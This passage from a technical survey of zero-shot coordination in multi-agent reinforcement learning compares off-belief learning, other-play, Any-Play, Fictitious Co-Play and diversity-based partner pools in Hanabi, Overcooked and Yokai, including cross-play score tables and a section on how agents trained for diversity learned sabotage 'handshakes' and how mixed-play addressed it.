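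In off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, an agent interprets past moves as if they all came from a fixed policy π₀, and assumes that all future moves will come from its own new policy. If π₀ is random, a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green. Agents can still choose useful hints because they expect partners to act sensibly on the facts.

A given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices determine exactly one policy. The agent's beliefs about hidden cards depend only on π₀, so one can compute the value of each action backwards from the last move. The agent chooses between equally good actions with equal probability, so ties do not lead to different policies. The theorem applies to games of limited length in which players take turns. In the three-lever game, where players move simultaneously, *Expected Return Symmetries* reports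 that the method leaves them choosing at random.

In Hanabi, the policy that uses no conventions scores 20.92 in self-play. Hu and colleagues then used each policy as the π₀ for the next, and the fourth level reached 23.76 in cross-play. The higher levels rely on conventions. A measure of this reliance in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) rises from 1.57 percentage points at level one to 21.68 at level five. Independent runs can still agree on these conventions because each level follows from the one below.

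Principals who use off-belief learning need to share a starting policy, a randomness setting and a number of levels. They also need a simulator and a model that estimates the hidden cards. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the model has to make estimates in situations unlike those it was trained on, and developed a method to make it more accurate.

### When equivariance is not enough

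Equivariance cannot guarantee good coordination, since a player who always moves at random is also equivariant, as Muglich and colleagues note. Coordination can still fail in newer games, such as the card game used as a benchmark in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025), where players must group face-down cards by colour. On each turn a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. Hints can be ambiguous or even false. Players can end the game early for a much higher score, but they lose if the cards are not yet in the right groups.

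The main tests used two players and nine cards, and the program gave agents a record of every card they had seen. The table shows average scores. For off-belief learning, it shows the level with the best cross-play score.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

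Five people playing without the memory aid averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Other-play outperformed the two methods that beat it in Hanabi. With three players, the high-entropy agents learned to end the game immediately.

These gaps are weaker evidence against equivariance than they appear, because the agents may not have been equivariant. Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave other-play two kinds of symmetry, colour permutations and rotations of the grid, and did not try to list every symmetry. Reflections of the grid, which they left out, also look like symmetries. The choice clearly matters, since the cross-play score was only 2.1 with colour permutations alone, while rotations alone did as well as both together. High entropy closed the gap only at settings where agents could no longer learn the game.

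In a simpler game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents try to pick the same one of five cards after seven rounds of deliberation. Other-play prevents them from agreeing on "always red" or "always left" but gives them no other way to coordinate, so they match only by chance. The paper's method, MATE, adds a map of which parts of the image the partner's network is focusing on. It also trains agents to attend to objects that the partner will soon focus on. With MATE, agents from separate runs matched 82% of the time.

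However, the comparison was unequal because the other methods could not see the partner's attention and had no other way in this game to find out what the partner was doing. Without such information, no label-free agent could beat chance. The fairest comparison is a version of MATE that kept other-play and the attention view but dropped the extra training on objects. It also stayed at chance, so the attention view alone was not enough. But the extra training used an object detector, which the other methods also lacked, and Benintendi and colleagues did not test high-entropy agents with the attention view.

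MATE's advantage was smaller in OvercookedV2, where agents can also learn from what a partner carries and cooks. In a different kitchen from the one used for expected return symmetries, it scored 132 in cross-play, against 125 for high entropy and 117 for other-play. Its lead over high entropy is within the margin of error. An earlier study had reported only 47 for other-play in the same kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues attribute other-play's improvement to centring each agent's view on the agent itself, which prevented conventions tied to fixed positions on the map. Other-play had been given only one symmetry, swapping the ingredients, which could not have removed those conventions.

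## Partners who do not follow the same rule

The 2020 optimality proof assumes the partner also uses other-play. In practice, the partner's designer might have programmed other-play differently or chosen another training method, and some partners will be people.

### The same method in different code

In Treutlein and colleagues' revised problem, principals share an idea but not an implementation. Wolski and colleagues came close to testing this in Yokai, the card-grouping game. They built 22 variants of other-play on top of IPPO and trained eight joint policies with each. The variants differed in details that earlier research had found to matter, such as the network design, the entropy coefficient, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. The team dropped the 11 variants that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. A principal could do the same, since measuring a self-play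 score requires no contact with anyone else.

In cross-play, pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different variants averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the code therefore seems to do no more harm than changing the random seed, which is reassuring for the many earlier studies that changed only the seed.

However, the lack of a gap does not mean that ties are harmless. Suppose that in the two-round lever game a share p of one variant's runs learns "repeat", and a share q of another's. Pairs from the two variants then average

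½(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If every variant splits evenly, this is zero both within and between variants, so the test would show no gap even though other-play had failed completely. A milder version of this could be happening in Yokai, where Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores cluster around several values.

One team also wrote all the variants. Separate teams might interpret a description of other-play differently and list different symmetries, and the choice of symmetries strongly affects other-play's scores in Yokai. Wolski and colleagues varied only the details of IPPO, and they note that they tested one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method.

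### Agents from different methods

*Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) objects that researchers have mostly tested zero-shot coordination by pairing agents from the same algorithm, which does not require them to play well with anyone else. The term seems to cover any unfamiliar partner. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) measured how much difference it makes in Hanabi when partners come from different algorithms. They collected 128 agents from nine algorithms and had every pair play 2,500 games, about 41 million in all.

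Two of the nine algorithms used the researchers' own method, Any-Play, which trains one player to cope with many styles of play. At the start of each training game, the second player receives a random number, usually from 1 to 64. Both players earn a bonus if the first player's network correctly predicts the number from the course of the game. The second player therefore develops recognisably different styles, and the first learns to respond to each. Only the first player takes part in the tests.

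| Method | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Ordinary self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

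The last column shows scores with agents from three algorithms that were not designed for unfamiliar partners. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task improved scores with partners from the same algorithm but not with partners from other algorithms. Adding it to plain SAD improved both. Off-belief learning scored highest with partners from the same algorithm and lowest with partners from other algorithms, presumably because all its agents reach the same policy and no other method produces that policy.

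These scores depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen borrowed from earlier work, 74 used SAD. The off-belief agents did not, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The off-belief agents were also level five, which relies most on conventions. Any-Play's lead over other-play is modest, and even its agents averaged only 7.4 points with ordinary self-play agents.

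Any-Play can also be sensitive to the number of styles used in training. In the cat/dog game, the player who sees the animal has four possible actions. When training used four styles, every pair of independently trained agents found the safe plan of showing the animal. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairs failed to find it.

### Best responses and the 0.9 lever

A designer who knows nothing about the partner's training could collect a pool of plausible partners and train a best response to a random draw from it, as research on "ad hoc teamwork" does. Treutlein and colleagues use the one-round lever game to show that the result depends on the pool.

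If the pool consists of self-play agents spread evenly over the nine levers worth 1, a best response never pulls the 0.9 lever, because nobody else does. Adding untrained partners doesn't change this, because with a partner who pulls all ten levers at random, pulling a lever worth 1 earns 0.1 on average and pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.09.

If two principals both train this way, they again match one time in nine. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that zero-shot coordination should instead assume that everyone has optimised for playing with strangers, which makes the 0.9 lever the obvious choice. But real partners may not have optimised for that.

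The better choice depends on how common each kind of partner is. If a share t of partners pulls the 0.9 lever and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the 0.9 lever is better when

0.9t > (1 − t)/9

which means when t is above about 11%. So the 0.9 lever can be the best choice even if most partners ignore it. If the other partners favour one lever, however, the threshold rises. When a quarter of all partners pull lever 7, for example, at least 28% must pull the 0.9 lever to make it worthwhile.

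### Two ways to build a pool

In 2021, two papers proposed general ways to build a pool of partners. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Cui and colleagues trained a small population by self-play together with one extra agent, the common best response. The training objective adds up the population's self-play scores, the extra agent's scores with each member and with itself, and a diversity bonus. The bonus is larger when it is easier to tell from a record of play which member produced it.

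In a short version of the paper, Lupu and colleagues write that symmetries are "not always present or known", so their method looks for solutions in how policies fit together. They tested it in a game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Rows one and two both score 1 with column one, and each other row scores 1 only with its own column. Two members of a population can therefore play differently and share a perfect partner only if they use the first two rows with column one. The best responses from 50 diverse populations learned this solution and coordinated perfectly with each other. Without the diversity bonus, they did only slightly better than chance.

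The same objective does not solve the original lever game. Suppose each agent always pulls the same lever and the common best response pulls the 0.9 lever. If the population has fewer than nine members, at least one lever worth 1 is unused. Moving everyone from the 0.9 lever to the unused one would keep the agents just as diverse and raise the payoff of each match from 0.9 to 1. Training therefore favours a lever worth 1, but nothing makes separate runs settle on the same one. Other-play avoids this problem by using the game's symmetries, which Trajectory Diversity was meant not to need.

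Lupu and colleagues expected the two methods to work well together and combined them in Hanabi by building the pool from other-play agents. They report an average cross-play score of 23.65 for individual other-play agents, 23.66 for best responses to an ordinary pool of them, and 24.09 with the diversity bonus, which accounted for nearly all of the gain. According to Lucas and Allen, however, Lupu's team had to change the rules of Hanabi to make the computation feasible, so these scores are not comparable with those from the standard game.

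The other method is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saved a copy of each before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. They then froze these 96 partners and trained one agent as a best response to all of them. The partners vary in their conventions because they come from different seeds, and in skill because they were saved at different stages. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

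Strouse and colleagues tested the agent in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players make and deliver soup. They used five kitchens and measured the average number of deliveries per game with partners the agent had not trained with.

| Training pool | Imitation of human players | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
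| Fictitious Co-Play, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained partners only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

### Does diversity help?

Removing the less skilled versions of the partners cut the score with the imitation of human players by more than half, even though the remaining pool still contained 32 separately trained agents and should have had about as many finished conventions as the full pool. Evidently, 32 sets of conventions were not enough without variety in skill.

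One possible reason is that clumsy partners leave the kitchen in situations that skilled partners never create. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfamiliar situations explain failures in the original game by also training agents on situations that unknown partners might cause. They concluded that most of the failures came from not having seen enough of the game, which in their view makes the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Fictitious Co-Play may therefore succeed partly because its agents see more of the kitchen, and less because they handle conventions. In OvercookedV2, wide experience alone was not enough for good coordination.

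In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested diversity directly. They used a search algorithm to build a population whose members divided up the kitchen tasks in as many different ways as possible. They compared it with populations from four earlier methods, including Trajectory Diversity and Fictitious Co-Play, and trained one agent with each population. The new population was the most diverse by their measure of variety in tasks, scoring 10.3 against 6.7 to 8.6 for the others. But the agent trained with it coordinated worst with unfamiliar partners, scoring 0.24 on a normalised scale, while the other agents scored 0.38 to 0.51.

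This is not evidence against every kind of diversity. The new population varied by far the least in skill, the kind of diversity that mattered most in Strouse and colleagues' experiment. The comparison also covers only five populations, so the correlations are rough.

The researchers explained this as the agent ignoring its partner. To test this, they swapped the partner halfway through a game. An agent that has learned how its partner behaves should do worse after the swap, and the agents from the four earlier populations did. The agent from the most diverse population did slightly better.

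Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a related problem in a game where Alice uses four signals to tell Bob a number. Bob learns the true number after each of 16 rounds, so he has time to work out her code. Their method groups training partners by how well they play together, trains a specialist for each group, and chooses a specialist by watching the new partner. A single best response did about as well as this method when the pool of training partners was small, but it increasingly settled on one fixed way of playing as the pool grew. The method also outperformed a single best response in Overcooked, by a margin that increased with the size of the pool.

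*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained partners across many automatically generated Overcooked kitchens and found that partner diversity improved coordination. Its agents tracked a partner's general skill, but not what the partner was about to do. A more varied pool of partners seems to help when an agent can recognise the differences between them and respond. Otherwise, the agent may do best in training by ignoring those differences.

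### When partners learn sabotage

Diversity is also hard to define. A measure based on actions counts two cooks who take different routes to the same pot as different, even if they work together perfectly. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore trained new pairs to score well in self-play but poorly with the conventions already in the pool.

But agents can meet this goal by failing on purpose. In one example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A partner from the same pair picks it up, and the two cook normally. If the plate stays there, the first cook ruins the game because it knows that its partner comes from another pair. Two pairs could cook in the same way and still look incompatible because of this "handshake". An agent that trains with them would mostly learn handshakes.

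Sarkar and colleagues' remedy is mixed-play, in which some training games start with a mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing. The game then switches to ordinary self-play at a random moment, without notice, and the agents earn points for cooperating. An agent can therefore no longer take a failed handshake as a sign that it should sabotage the game. In a user study, an agent trained with the resulting conventions outperformed the self-play and action-diversity baselines in Overcooked.

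*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) treats such sabotage as a general problem of adversarial training in cooperative games. The players share a reward, so an agent can make its partner fail only by failing too. The paper's method, rational policy gradient, requires each agent to learn a policy that would be best with some possible partner. The method is meant to find weaknesses and new conventions without rewarding sabotage.

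### Human partners

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* called cross-play "a cheap proxy" for how well a training method might work with people. But people can use information that other-play deliberately removes. In Schelling's New York problem, the friends can choose a famous meeting place (a focal point) because they know the city and expect each other to think of it. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden studied how people make these choices in experiments published in 1994. Treutlein and colleagues set focal points aside and consider only the structure of the game.

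If the ten levers had visible numbers, many people might pull lever 1. Lever 1 would be a better choice than the 0.9 lever if the share of people pulling it were more than nine tenths of the share pulling the 0.9 lever. Other-play could not learn this habit, however common it was, because its training keeps reshuffling the numbers.

The evidence from people is mixed. Other-play did better with people than a self-play agent in the small 2020 Hanabi test. But Lucas and Allen cite a later study by Siu and colleagues, in which people reacted badly to a Hanabi agent with some of the best cross-play scores of its time and strongly preferred a teammate that had not been optimised for cross-play.

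Strouse and colleagues ran a larger test in Overcooked. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of agents, and after every two games said which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries, and people preferred it to every other agent, including one trained with an imitation of human players. In kitchens with two cooking pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

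The Overcooked study did not include other-play, and the 2020 test predates Fictitious Co-Play. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes such methods easier to compare. It pairs Hanabi agents with stand-ins trained on records of human games, so researchers can repeat the test without recruiting new players.
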